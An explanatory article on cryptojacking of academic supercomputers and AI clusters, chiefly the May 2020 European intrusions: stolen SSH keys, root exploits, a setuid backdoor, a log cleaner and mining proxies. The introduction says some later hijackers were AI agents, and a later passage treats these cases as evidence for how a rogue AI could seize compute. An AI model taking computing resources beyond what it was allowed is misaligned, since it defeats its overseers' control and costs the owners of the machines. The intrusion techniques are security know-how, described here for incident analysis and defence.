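# Hijacking of supercomputers and AI training clusters for cryptomining

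## How computing clusters work and why miners want them

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers, without permission, for mining, the calculation that earns cryptocurrency. Since 2020, intruders have hijacked some very large machines. They entered academic supercomputers in Europe with stolen logins, and artificial intelligence (AI) clusters through control interfaces that operators had left open to the internet. In a few later cases, the hijacker was an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The purpose was often mining, although people who dealt with the 2020 intrusions still disagree about the motive.

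A cluster is many computers joined by a fast network and used as one machine, and a supercomputer is a very large cluster. The individual computers, or nodes, have the same kinds of parts as a laptop. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says a cluster can have from a few nodes to tens of thousands. Some nodes also hold GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, which researchers use for simulations and for training AI models. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), an account by the academic who led the University of Bath's response in 2020, says that Bath's cluster at the time had 3,000 processor cores and cost £1.2 million, while ARCHER, the national machine in Edinburgh, had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million.

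### A researcher's job on a supercomputer

ARCHER2, the successor to ARCHER, was the UK's national supercomputer until late 2026. According to its *Quickstart for users*, a researcher got a project code, usually from the scientist in charge of the project, and used the service's website to apply for an account. The project's leader or manager had to approve the application. The researcher then connected over SSH (Secure Shell), an encrypted protocol for running commands on a remote machine. *Security in an evolving European HPC Ecosystem* (Pleiter, Varrette and colleagues, 2021) describes SSH as the default way to access European supercomputers.

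Researchers connect to a login node, which accepts connections from outside the cluster. Many people use login nodes at once to edit files, prepare programs and do a little testing. The heavy work runs on the compute nodes, which users normally reach through the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where and when. The researcher writes a short script that specifies how many compute nodes the job needs, for how long, and which project's budget it will use, and then submits the script to a queue.

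ARCHER2 used a scheduler called Slurm. The company behind Slurm estimates that about 65% of the world's supercomputers use it, according to *Pwning Supercomputers* (Lazard, 2026). When enough nodes are free, Slurm, not the researcher, chooses which ones to use, and a small Slurm agent on each node starts the program under the researcher's user number. The node's operating system therefore applies the same permissions as the login node. By default, Slurm identifies who sent the job through a second program, Munge, which issues tickets containing the user's number. Every node checks these tickets with the same secret key.

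The program reads its data from a shared file system, which both login nodes and compute nodes can access, and writes its results there. On many clusters, this file system includes each user's home directory. ARCHER2's operators made home directories inaccessible from the compute nodes and gave users a separate working area for jobs.

Jobs can be long, and Bath allowed them to run for up to a week. Before updating the system software, the administrators had to let running jobs finish, which could take a week or more, so they updated about once a year. Davenport concedes that this has downsides but thinks it is hard to avoid with week-long jobs.

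### Keys, passphrases and root access

Many researchers log in with an SSH key, which is a pair of files. The user copies the public file to each machine they want to access and keeps the private file on their own computer. At login, the user's computer proves that it holds the private file without sending it, and the remote machine checks the proof against the public file. A passphrase encrypts the private file, so a thief who copies it cannot use it without the passphrase.

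The passphrase is the weak point, because the standard program for making keys accepts an empty one and typing a passphrase for every file transfer is tedious. Administrators see only the public half of the key, so, as Davenport points out, they cannot tell whether the user has protected the private half, or even which machine it is on.

Computing centres disagree about whether users should log in with keys or passwords. Pleiter and colleagues, writing for a partnership of European centres, recommended allowing only keys, because attackers can guess passwords by brute force. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich tells its users to prefer passwords. Its login guide, *ssh*, strongly discourages keys because thieves steal them, and threatens to block anyone whose key for logging in from outside has an empty passphrase. A second factor helps against both guessing and theft, and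 LRZ requires one. ARCHER2 also required one, a time-based one-time code that users entered in addition to using their key.

Credential theft matters more in academic computing than elsewhere because researchers rarely stay on one machine. They start on a university cluster and work up to regional, national and European ones, and Davenport says that heavy users and their research students hold accounts on as many machines as they can. People then log in from one cluster to another to move data or submit work, and some keep private keys on the first cluster to do this. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions*, introduced after a security incident, says that ideally the university's machines should hold no private keys except for local use. SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and often a second file records which username and key to use on each. An intruder who takes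 over an account may therefore find both a working key and a list of the machines that accept it. Intruders appear to have moved between European centres in this way in May 2020.

An ordinary account gives access to its owner's files and whatever others have chosen to share. Root access gives an intruder full administrative control of a machine, including the ability to read other users' files and private keys and to alter the logs. Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on all of them, depending on how the operators have configured the system. One reason is that every node holds the same secret Munge key, so an intruder with root on one can copy the key and submit jobs in any user's name. According to Lazard, operators accept this risk because the nodes are nearly identical, and a weakness that gives root on one will normally give it on another.

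A miner doesn't need root access, because a stolen ordinary account is enough to submit jobs. But the scheduler would record those jobs under the account owner's name, and they would use up a project's budget, so someone might eventually ask about them.

### A job on a Ray cluster

Much AI work runs on smaller clusters that a company assembles from rented cloud machines. Ray, open-source software maintained by the company Anyscale, is a common way to turn such machines into a cluster. An engineer rents several machines with GPUs and starts Ray on one of them, called the head. The engineer gives the head's address to the other machines, called workers, so they can join. The engineer then submits a Python program through the Jobs API, Ray's interface for accepting work. Ray splits the program into tasks, places them on workers with free processors and passes data between them. It can also add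 machines when the work grows.

Google Cloud recommends running many Ray clusters side by side under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a pool of machines, so that different teams can share the same accelerators. It says the separation between clusters is sufficient only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data.

A Ray cluster is laid out much like a supercomputer, except that its head node serves as both login node and scheduler. Supercomputers are designed to admit outsiders. Bath's had 400 users, half of them students, and a national centre admits people from many institutions whom its staff have never met. Each user therefore has an approved account and a user number that is attached to every job. Ray's designers assumed instead that everyone who could reach the cluster was a colleague. The *Security* page of Ray's documentation states that the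 software has no access controls between developers using a cluster and does not try to isolate their jobs from one another. Anyone who can connect to the Jobs API or the Dashboard can run any code on the machines, including a program that installs an intruder's tools.

The documentation is open about this and makes the people who deploy the cluster responsible for protecting it. They must keep it on a closed network and let in only trusted parties. That is reasonable as long as someone does secure the cluster, but the person starting Ray can't always do so. In a post on Ray's forum, *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user with a handful of GPU machines worried that any computer could connect and execute code. Firewall rules might have fixed the problem, but the user lacked the root access needed to set them. Attackers had been exploiting open Ray clusters since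 2023 by the time version 2.52.0 offered token authentication, which accepts only requests that carry a secret. The documentation describes this as an extra layer on top of a closed network rather than a substitute for one.

### What a miner does

A cryptocurrency is a public ledger of payments, and miners add transactions to it one block at a time. To add a block, a miner's computer combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation whose output nobody can predict without doing it. If the output falls below a target set by the network, the miner can add the block and collect newly issued coins. If not, the computer changes the number and tries again. There is no known shortcut, so a miner's share of the blocks equals, on average, its share of all the guesses. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with one millionth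 of the network's computing power would wait about 19 years on average for a win. Most small miners therefore join a mining pool. The pool's server gives each member different guesses to try, counts the near misses they send back as evidence of work, and divides the winnings accordingly, so members receive a small, steady income.

Mining suits stolen machines unusually well. An intruder needs only to install the hashing software and point it at a pool, as Bitcoin Magazine explained when discussing an early case of supercomputer mining. Little data goes in or out, whereas training a large AI model means moving large data sets and keeping many GPUs in step. Each guess is independent of the last, so if an administrator switches off one node, the thief loses almost nothing and the other nodes carry on. The pool pays to a wallet address that need not be linked to a name, and Monero, a cryptocurrency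 that is hard to trace, can be mined on the ordinary processors that every cluster has. Most importantly, the owner pays for the hardware and electricity, so even a poor return is profit for the thief. Returns on one's own equipment can be dismal. A blogger at the University of Salford mined for three weeks with a specialist USB device and earned coins nominally worth 94.5 US cents at March 2014 prices.

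### Insider mining before 2020

In most known cases of mining on supercomputers before 2020, the miners already had access. In February 2014, administrators at Harvard found a mining operation on Odyssey, a research cluster with 14,000 cores according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). A member of the university had set it up to mine dogecoin, a relative of Bitcoin, for a contest, and it was using significant resources. Harvard permanently barred the person from its research computing facilities. One researcher there, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, guessed that several days of mining could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. Later that year, the US government banned another researcher for mining bitcoin on supercomputers, according to CoinDesk's *US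 Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014).

In February 2018, Russian authorities arrested staff of the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, the closed city where the Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapon, for trying to mine cryptocurrency on one of the centre's supercomputers. The machine was supposed to stay offline, and *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (Morris, 2018) reports that connecting it to the internet alerted the security department. The group had worked mostly at night, on idle computers, between May and September 2017, and court materials put the damage at $17,700. In autumn 2019, a local court fined one of the three defendants $7,000, gave another a four-year suspended sentence and sent the third to a penal colony for three years and three months, according to *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining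 Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (The Moscow Times, 2019). The known cases are only those that somebody noticed, and an insider with a named account is easier to identify than a stranger using a stolen one.

A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside its developers' control, would also need computers to run on. People train and run AI models on GPU clusters today, so each hijacking is some evidence of how hard these clusters are to seize and how long an intruder can keep using them.

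## The May 2020 intrusions into European academic supercomputers

In May 2020, computing centres in Germany, the UK and Switzerland discovered that intruders had broken into their supercomputers. Within about a week, the centres had disconnected roughly a dozen machines from the internet. Most earlier cases involved insiders, but these intruders came from outside. They used logins stolen from researchers and searched each machine they entered for a way into others. It is disputed whether they came to mine cryptocurrency, and the University of Edinburgh denied that this was the aim at ARCHER, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

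### The week of 11 May

The first break-ins happened months before the centres closed their machines. In *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, a talk on how the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) responded, Buchmüller (2020) dated them to between November 2019 and March 2020. The Cyber Post, citing the journalist Patrick Beuth of *Der Spiegel*, reported seven attacks, apparently on the NEMO cluster in Freiburg, beginning on 9 January. The University of Bath's team concluded that its machine had come under attack later, from 3 May.

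The earliest public sign was a status notice dated Sunday 10 May, in which Stuttgart's computing centre reported that Hawk, a supercomputer inaugurated that February, was down because of a security incident, according to BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* (2020). On Monday 11 May, the ARCHER team in Edinburgh closed the system to users, citing a "security exploitation" on the login nodes. SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020) reports that running and queued jobs continued, but nobody could log in. The same day bwHPC, which coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced that five systems were unavailable: Hawk, two clusters at KIT, one in Ulm and one in Tübingen. Its short notice, *IT security incident*, gave no cause and no date for reopening.

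Three more German centres took systems offline on Thursday 14 May, according to Cimpanu's ZDNet article *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* (2020). LRZ, near Munich, disconnected its high-performance machines, Jülich shut down three systems, including JUWELS, and Dresden's technical university closed Taurus. Davenport gives 300,000 processor cores for LRZ's SuperMUC, which makes it larger than ARCHER, and 120,000 for JUWELS, which makes it about the same size. On Friday the Helmholtz research centre in Dresden (HZDR) closed SSH access to four of its own systems for a week, according to its notice to users, *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020). The Swiss national centre, CSCS, suspended outside access on Saturday 16 May after detecting malicious activity, SecurityWeek reported.

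Reopening took between ten days and more than a month. ARCHER came back on 21 May, after its operators had reset every password and key, restored the machine's local file systems to their state before the compromise, and scanned its other file systems for files the intruders might have left. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*, counted 2,476 self-service requests from users in May, up from 226 in April, and attributed the rise to the resets. LRZ's machines kept computing, but on 1 June researchers still could not reach them to collect results. The centre planned to reopen them at first only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when its staff could watch them more closely. KIT's two clusters returned in mid-June, according to KIT (2020).

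### Confirmed sites and rumoured ones

Some of these centres openly described an intrusion. Simpson and colleagues list ARCHER among many compromised computers in the UK and Europe. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), director Dieter Kranzlmüller said that someone had penetrated and manipulated the centre's systems. KIT published details of what it found, and the director of CSCS spoke of illegal access. The Helmholtz centre named the four affected systems.

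Stuttgart, Jülich and Dresden's technical university admitted only to a security incident or a security issue. A source at Jülich told the German blogger Felix von Leitner that staff had identified a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on several machines. The account of the intrusion at Freiburg's NEMO comes from press reports. Security Boulevard's *11-Plus Supercomputers Hacked With Cryptominers* (2020) quotes Beuth's eventual count of at least 11 compromised supercomputers in Europe.

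On 13 May, von Leitner passed on a rumour from colleagues in Poland that a supercomputer in Barcelona was also affected. Cimpanu described the Spanish case as rumoured too, but Infosecurity Magazine later listed an unnamed facility in Barcelona among the institutions hit. According to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), someone in Spain had uploaded a copy of the intruders' tools to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware. The upload makes a Spanish victim plausible but doesn't show that the victim was in Barcelona.

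Not all the machines taken offline had been compromised. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that the operators of Isambard, a regional machine in England, took it offline although they had no evidence that anyone had got in. Belgium's Flemish centres found nothing abnormal but still revoked every SSH key uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020). Göttingen's centre looked for traces of the hack, found none and stayed open, according to GWDG's *Information*, a notice to its users.

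### From one centre to the next

In all the attacks, the intruders got into the supercomputers by logging in over SSH as legitimate users, according to the paper that accompanied the KIT talk (Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, 2020). It is unclear where the first stolen login came from. KIT's staff learned that the intruders had also taken over some researchers' workstations and laptops, as well as outside servers that submitted jobs automatically, but could not find out how. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a body that coordinates research computing across Europe, traced logins to the University of Krakow, Shanghai Jiaotong University and the China Science and Technology Network. It believed intruders had compromised those networks too, so the login addresses are poor evidence of who was responsible.

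A stolen login put the intruder on a login node with the rights of one ordinary user. The next step was to become root through a local privilege escalation, which exploits an operating system flaw that only someone already logged in can use. Such a flaw may matter little on a laptop with one user, but on a login node with hundreds of users, it lets an intruder with any one account get into everyone's files.

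Once they had root access, the intruders searched the machine for credentials that would get them into others. Buchmüller and colleagues found that the intruders took private SSH keys, files of password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack), databases from password managers, and passwords that users had written into configuration files or typed on the command line. On some systems, the intruders had also tampered with the SSH programs to capture credentials.

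The intruders could learn where the keys would work by reading the two files that hold a user's past SSH connections and login settings, which Davenport calls "the answer to a villain's prayer". They also searched login records and users' command histories for further targets. A key without a passphrase worked immediately, and the KIT team saw such keys used right away. At the next centre, the intruder again had only an ordinary user's access and repeated the same steps.

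Many administrators blamed the users. An anonymous commenter on the technology site Slashdot, who claimed to work in high-performance computing in the UK, had revoked every key on one system because some users kept private keys without passphrases. But cloud services and online guides had encouraged this habit. Lafayette notes in *Monitoring HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH* that many cloud services give new customers a key with no passphrase, and another administrator, quoted by Security Boulevard, complained that online guides recommend leaving it out. A centre can search its own disks for such keys, but not its users' own computers. At the University of Melbourne, Lafayette's team could check more than 3,000 accounts in under 1.5 seconds.

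Passphrases might not have stopped the intruders. Many users run an SSH agent, a program that keeps the unlocked key in memory so they type the passphrase only once, and an intruder with root access can use the key from there. A commenter quoted by Security Boulevard made this argument at the time, adding that the intruders could also record what users typed. The KIT team's findings partly support this, since it found doctored SSH programs and hints that the intruders had tried to crack passphrases on separate machines. A passphrase would have slowed the intruders down, and might have protected users who did not log in while the intruders were there.

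The route was typical. Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks*, examined six publicly documented attacks on supercomputers, including the one on ARCHER. All six began at the login nodes and spread between organisations. The sample is small and may overrepresent attacks that spread, because they are more likely to become public.

### The two hidden programs

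The intruders left a backdoor on most of the machines they entered, and often a second program to remove traces of their activity. They put both files in a system directory meant for font settings. The file names, .fonts and .low, began with a full stop, which hides a file from an ordinary Linux directory listing.

The backdoor relied on a standard Linux feature called setuid. A Linux program usually runs with the rights of the person who starts it, but root can mark a program with the setuid flag to make it run with its owner's rights instead. Linux uses this for jobs such as letting ordinary users change their own passwords in a file that only root may edit. The intruders' program belonged to root, carried the flag and, as Cado found, did nothing except open a command line. Anyone who started it from an ordinary account had full control of the machine. The intruders therefore had to exploit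 a flaw only once on each system, because the backdoor would still work for anyone with a valid login even if the administrators later fixed the flaw.

The other program, .low, deleted traces of the intruder from several log files. Cado's analyst thought it quite subtle. Robert Helling, a physicist in Munich who analysed both programs after the attacks reached a computing centre he used, was less impressed. He wrote that an amateur could work out what they did and that leaving a setuid backdoor in the file system was hardly secretive. Buchmüller described a different part of the operation, the theft of credentials, as very sophisticated.

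The tools were crude, but they evaded one standard method of detection. Security teams often share fingerprints of malicious files, which are short strings that a hash function calculates from a file's contents. A change anywhere in the file produces a different string. Tillmann Werner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the intruders had compiled their tools on the victims' machines, turning the source code into working programs there. Clusters have compilers installed for their users, and their software versions differ, so the same source code can produce a slightly different file on each. Cado listed six copies of the backdoor and eight of the log cleaner, all with different fingerprints. Its analyst noted that in ordinary attacks on servers, several victims upload the identical file.

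An administrator who searched only for published fingerprints could therefore have missed both tools. Werner published detection rules that matched short byte sequences common to the different copies. Davenport used a simpler test, which was whether a machine had a setuid file called .fonts. When another UK centre's fingerprints reached Bath, Davenport told the team to forget them, because nobody had a legitimate reason to have such a file.

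The log cleaner also makes the logs less reliable as evidence. Kranzlmüller told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that LRZ's log files showed no sign of large amounts of data leaving, but the intruders could have altered those files. The dates of the first break-ins are uncertain for the same reason. Another hidden program, Kobalos, was also found on large research clusters, but WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that it was in use before these incidents and that the techniques were different.

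### The flaw that gave root access

Nobody has publicly identified the flaw that the intruders used to gain root access at ARCHER, Bath or most of the other centres. Simpson and colleagues mention that Cray/HPE, ARCHER's manufacturer, recognised the footprint of an exploit that another site had warned it about, but do not name the exploit.

Press reports named a vulnerability, CVE-2019-15666, which the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The number can be traced to the Slashdot comment of 13 May, which said the intruders might be using one or more methods, "possibly CVE-2019-15666". The commenter was well informed, since two network addresses in the comment appeared in EGI's advisory two days later, but was guessing about the vulnerability. Cado quoted the comment in its post of 16 May, and its own analysis covered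 only the backdoor and the log cleaner, neither of which contains an exploit. That same day, Cimpanu attributed the number to an analysis by Chris Doman, Cado's co-founder, and wrote that the attackers "appear to have used" it. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a claim. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* later stated it as fact.

The best forensic evidence came from Germany in November 2020 and pointed to other flaws. Buchmüller reported that investigators had recovered exploit programs from two supercomputers and that the intruders had used the programs. Both seemed to be adapted from public demonstration code for kernel flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2018. Buchmüller suspected that the intruders kept an up-to-date collection of exploits.

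Davenport, by contrast, writes in slides dated June 2026 that people without access to classified information still do not know what the hack was, and that it seems to have been a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. That may be true of Bath, but the German finds suggest that the intruders tried whatever suited each machine, so there may never have been a single exploit to identify. A flaw that is already public can also work for months on a cluster that its administrators update once a year.

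### Eleven days at Bath

The University of Bath had no plan for a security incident on its cluster, Balena, which had 400 users. When the university had to deal with the intrusions, no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic.

The first warning arrived at 23:23 on Monday 11 May, when Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded to the system administrator an e-mail about "issues" with ARCHER and possibly a second Edinburgh machine. Davenport remarks that the subject line was weak. Early the next afternoon, the administrator, the university's IT security manager and a software engineer began working on the problem and asked Davenport to lead the response. By 16:16 they had established that one of the accounts involved could be used to reach Balena. At 18:04 the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, but advised blocking connections from Balena to other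 machines. Davenport agreed within three minutes. The block stopped intruders from using Balena to reach other centres, though it did not protect Balena.

By late that evening the team knew that intruders had logged in, and Davenport approved a report to the incident response team for UK universities. The engineer had sent it by 09:37 on Wednesday, but it did not arrive, and Davenport discovered that the mail system was treating all messages about the incident as spam. At 14:40 the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena. The security manager agreed, and at 15:27, some 40 hours after the first warning, the administrator told users that the system was offline. Just before midnight, the team received a description of the two hidden files from one of the regional centres.

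The team had no evidence that the intruders had installed a program to record passwords on Balena, but could not rule it out. This mattered because Bath used a single password for almost everything, from desktop computers to the system on which it was about to hold online examinations for the first time, starting on Monday 18 May. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 people at the university change their passwords, three days before the exams. Davenport instead required a change only from those who had used Balena while it was under attack, knowing that the students among Balena's users had no exams in the first week. By Davenport's own assessment, the decision was a success.

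The team then had to decide when Balena was safe to reopen, without knowing how the intruders had gained root access. The administrator tried to rebuild the cluster on Scientific Linux 6.10, a newer release of its operating system, but had trouble with a file system from a different supplier, and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. On 20 May the team gave up on 6.10, which was not guaranteed to fix the flaw the intruders had used, and settled for an updated version of the existing release. Balena returned to service on the afternoon of 22 May.

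Davenport is most critical of how slowly the warnings travelled. Word of the danger passed from Jülich to Cray's German branch, then to its British branch, and then to ARCHER. Jülich therefore knew enough by 11 May to raise the alarm, three days before it announced its own shutdown. In the UK, the regional centres kept information largely to themselves. Bath received the first e-mail only because its manager was on their mailing list through work on Isambard, and universities without such a link were much worse off. Within Bath, the news did not get beyond the director of IT. The pro-vice-chancellor for research heard it as a rumour on 19 May, and the vice-chancellor was angry.

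On the evening of 13 May, Steffen (2020) asked a mailing list at RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, whether anyone knew which flaws the attackers were using and whether Aachen's own cluster was affected. The message linked to four centres' status pages and von Leitner's blog. The university answered the second question the next day in its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (RWTH Aachen, 2020), saying that to the best of its knowledge the cluster was not affected.

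### The 2004 intrusions

Intruders had moved through American computing centres in much the same way sixteen years earlier. In April 2004, Stanford University warned that it and many other research institutions had become targets. According to Stanford ITSS's *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004), the attackers usually got in by cracking passwords or capturing them as they crossed a network, then gained root access through local flaws. According to SDSC (2004), the San Diego Supercomputer Center believed that an intruder had been in a number of its systems over four days, and it reinstalled all of them. Fisher's *Crackers Redux* (2004) also lists a centre in Las Vegas and parts of TeraGrid, a network linking US supercomputers, among the victims. To keep their access, the intruders added their own SSH key to the list of keys that a machine would accept.

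Sweden's national supercomputer centre had a similar break-in that June, though there is no proof that the same people were behind it. In *Security breach*, Nixon (2004) told users that someone had stolen the passwords of researchers who connected from compromised computers at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. The centre disabled every account and sent new passwords by post.

In the American case, investigators did discover more of what the intruder was after, and the supercomputer break-ins were part of a much wider campaign. In May 2004, security specialists monitoring the intruder from the laboratories saw the intruder steal passwords for computers at Cisco, the maker of network equipment. They warned the company, but the intruder copied some of its source code almost at once, according to a press report circulated as ISN's *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators*.

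Fisher reports that the flaws behind the Stanford break-ins had been public for some time and that patches existed for all of them, so Stanford could be sure of closing the holes, but Bath could not. The intruders in 2020 also stole SSH keys, whereas those at Stanford had stolen passwords. SSH's encryption defeats eavesdroppers on the network, and Davenport thinks it was well suited to a world in which the enemy was outside. But the 2020 intruders were on the machines at either end of the connection, where the keys were.

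## Whether the 2020 intruders were mining

Investigators found mining software at some of the sites broken into in May 2020, but at ARCHER, LRZ and Bath, the people who dealt with the break-ins either denied that mining was involved or saw no proof of it. Press reports usually describe the intrusions as a mining campaign. That description comes mainly from an advisory that EGI's security team published on 15 May 2020, which covered two separate incidents.

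### Two incidents in one advisory

EGI described two incidents, whose reference numbers appear to be the dates 21 April and 12 May 2020. In both, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move between academic data centres. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* quotes EGI as writing that the two "may or may not be correlated". In a passage quoted by The Block, EGI's advisory also said that a malicious group was targeting academic data centres "for CPU mining purposes", meaning mining on ordinary processors.

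Press accounts differ on how much that statement covered. The Cyber Post reported that the intruders had mined Monero in both incidents and that one actor appeared to be responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* also tied both incidents to mining, but called them only potentially related.

More technical accounts link only the April incident to mining. Cado Security wrote that the machines compromised in April communicated with a mining pool's server, while the May incident involved the .fonts backdoor and the .low log cleaner. However, a later line in Cado's post places the pool server in the May incident. Léveillé and Sanmillan's *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (2021), a study for the security company ESET, is a better authority. They had exchanged information with the security team at the physics laboratory CERN, which played a large part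 in handling the attacks. They describe the April incident as a mining campaign with its own set of tools. The May incident was more widespread, but nobody had identified a payload, the program that carries out the intruder's purpose.

Much of the publicity concerned machines that belong with the May incident. A regional centre described files from the intrusion to Bath, and Robert Helling analysed others in Munich. These files were the backdoor and the log cleaner, which would be equally useful to a miner or a spy.

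The press treated the two incidents as one within a day. Cimpanu's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* appeared on 16 May, when none of the centres it named had published details of the intrusions. Chris Doman of Cado had told Cimpanu that there was no official evidence of a single group behind all the break-ins, only similar file names and network addresses that suggested one. But the article, as BornCity summarised it, described a single sequence in which the attackers got in with a stolen login, used a kernel flaw to become root and then installed a Monero miner. Cado was more cautious in its own post, which said that EGI had reported mining malware and that, if this was true, the attackers were more likely to be criminals after money than spies. BornCity, which had just written that the operators were puzzled about the purpose of the backdoor, added a section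 headed "It's about crypto mining" after Cimpanu's article appeared.

In a statement updated on 20 May, EGI (2020) narrowed its own claim, writing that attackers had targeted supercomputers across Europe and that mining malware had affected them "in some instances". It had no evidence at that point that its own federation's data centres were affected, so it was probably relying on what other organisations had told it about their machines. In *Attacking disjoined federation the old way*, a talk at EGI's conference that November, Brillault (2020) wrote that "our communities" had been victims of attacks on several sites and infrastructures. That phrase may cover more than the federation's data centres, so it does not necessarily contradict EGI's May statement.

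### How the mining operation worked

The miners gave the hijacked machines different jobs. CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) lists four.

- Mining hosts ran a hidden program that mined Monero.
- Mining proxies relayed the miners' traffic. A mining host connected to a proxy, which passed the traffic to other proxies and eventually to the mining server.
- General-purpose proxies relayed any kind of traffic. The intruder connected to them over SSH, often through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from.
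- Tunnel hosts forwarded connections to private network addresses, which computers on the internet cannot reach directly.

An administrator who checked a mining host's connections might therefore have seen traffic to another research machine but none to an obvious mining pool. The tunnels would have been useful because compute nodes often have only private addresses, and an intruder who controlled one machine with an outside connection could reach the nodes through it. Changing how a Linux machine forwards traffic normally requires root access, so the intruders probably had more than ordinary stolen accounts at these sites.

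In one case the miner was set to run only at night, most likely to avoid detection, according to The Cyber Post's report on EGI's findings. The staff at Sarov had also done most of their mining at night. Running only at night would have cut the intruders' income by perhaps half or more. It would have hidden the miner better from people than from monitoring software. A researcher may notice a slow login node when working in the afternoon, but software can record processor use at any hour.

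There is little reason to doubt that the intruders were mining at the sites where EGI's team found this evidence, because someone who wanted only to read files would have had no use for a chain of mining proxies.

### The links between the incidents

If the same people were behind both incidents, mining would be a more plausible motive at the other sites too. Cado described two pieces of evidence that they were.

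One link between the two incidents is a compromised computer at a university in Kraków, from which intruders logged in during both. By itself this is weak evidence that the same intruders were responsible, because several intruders can control the same badly protected machine without knowing about one another, and people who break into computers sometimes sell the access. Cado thought the incidents probably took place at about the same time, which makes a coincidence slightly less likely.

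The other is a certificate, a file that a server presents to identify itself when it sets up an encrypted connection. The mining pool's server was not open to the public, and Cado thought the attackers probably ran it themselves. Its certificate was self-signed, meaning no outside authority had vouched for it. Cado found eight other servers that seemed to have used the same certificate at some point. One, at the China Science and Technology Network, was linked to attacks in both incidents. Another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at a well-known American university, which Cado was contacting because it might be another victim.

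This is better evidence than the shared computer in Kraków. Some software comes with a ready-made certificate, so unrelated servers can share one, but a popular program would probably have left it on far more than nine servers. Someone seems to have set up the pool server and the Chinese server in the same way, and the Chinese server was also involved in the May incident. Cado concluded only that the servers had "some shared configuration". EGI believed the Chinese network was itself compromised, so a second group could have been using the same server.

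Even a single group may not have mined on every system it broke into. On 19 May, Davenport told Bath's pro-vice-chancellor for research that there was evidence that the hackers had done preparatory work, but no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. They may have been preparing to mine when the administrators disconnected the machine, or may have wanted access for something else.

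### Doubts at the computing centres

The University of Edinburgh gave the firmest denial. A spokesman told The Block that media reports linking the ARCHER incident to cryptocurrency mining were "incorrect", and that there was no evidence of an effect on research, client or personal data. On 21 May The Block amended its article to say that, according to ARCHER's operators, the attackers had not been trying to install mining tools there.

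The denial deserves weight because the operators had direct access to the machine and were working with its manufacturer and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But the university published no evidence and did not say what the intruders had wanted instead. It would also have been easier for its staff to establish that they had found no miner than that the intruders had never meant to install one.

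LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, was more cautious. In an interview LRZ published in June 2020, he said that mining and the theft of coronavirus research were both only theories, which the centre could neither confirm nor rule out. He called EGI's account of mining a hypothesis that nobody had yet proved. He also said that LRZ monitored its systems constantly and would have noticed at once if power consumption had suddenly risen.

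That is a good argument against mining on a large part of LRZ's supercomputer. It is weaker against mining on a few processors, whose consumption might not stand out from the ordinary variations of such a large machine. It also doesn't apply to other centres, where monitoring may have been worse. Léveillé and Sanmillan report that most of the research computing centres attacked in this period were poorly prepared for forensic work, especially for tracing what an intruder had done. The absence of a known payload at such a centre is therefore only weak evidence against mining.

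Kranzlmüller personally found the espionage theory hard to believe. LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the beginning of 2020, when the first break-ins happened. The data and algorithms were so specialised that outsiders could hardly have used them, and the researchers would publish their results anyway. These arguments apply to coronavirus research at LRZ, and don't rule out an intruder who wanted other data or who collected logins to use or sell later.

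In the 2026 slides, Davenport is still unconvinced that the intruders came to mine and thinks the mining "might well be camouflage". Others, unnamed in the slides, share these doubts. A spy might want an administrator to find a miner, remove it and look no further, but the intruders in the April incident tried to avoid detection. They hid their program, sent their traffic through proxies and in one case mined only at night. Camouflage is also a poor explanation for sites where nobody found a miner. The slides contain no evidence for the idea, though Davenport's doubts do show how little anyone knew about the motive at Bath.

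### Kobalos

Another group was breaking into research clusters at the time, using a small program that ESET's researchers called Kobalos. Its earliest confirmed use was in late 2019, and its operators remained active throughout 2020.

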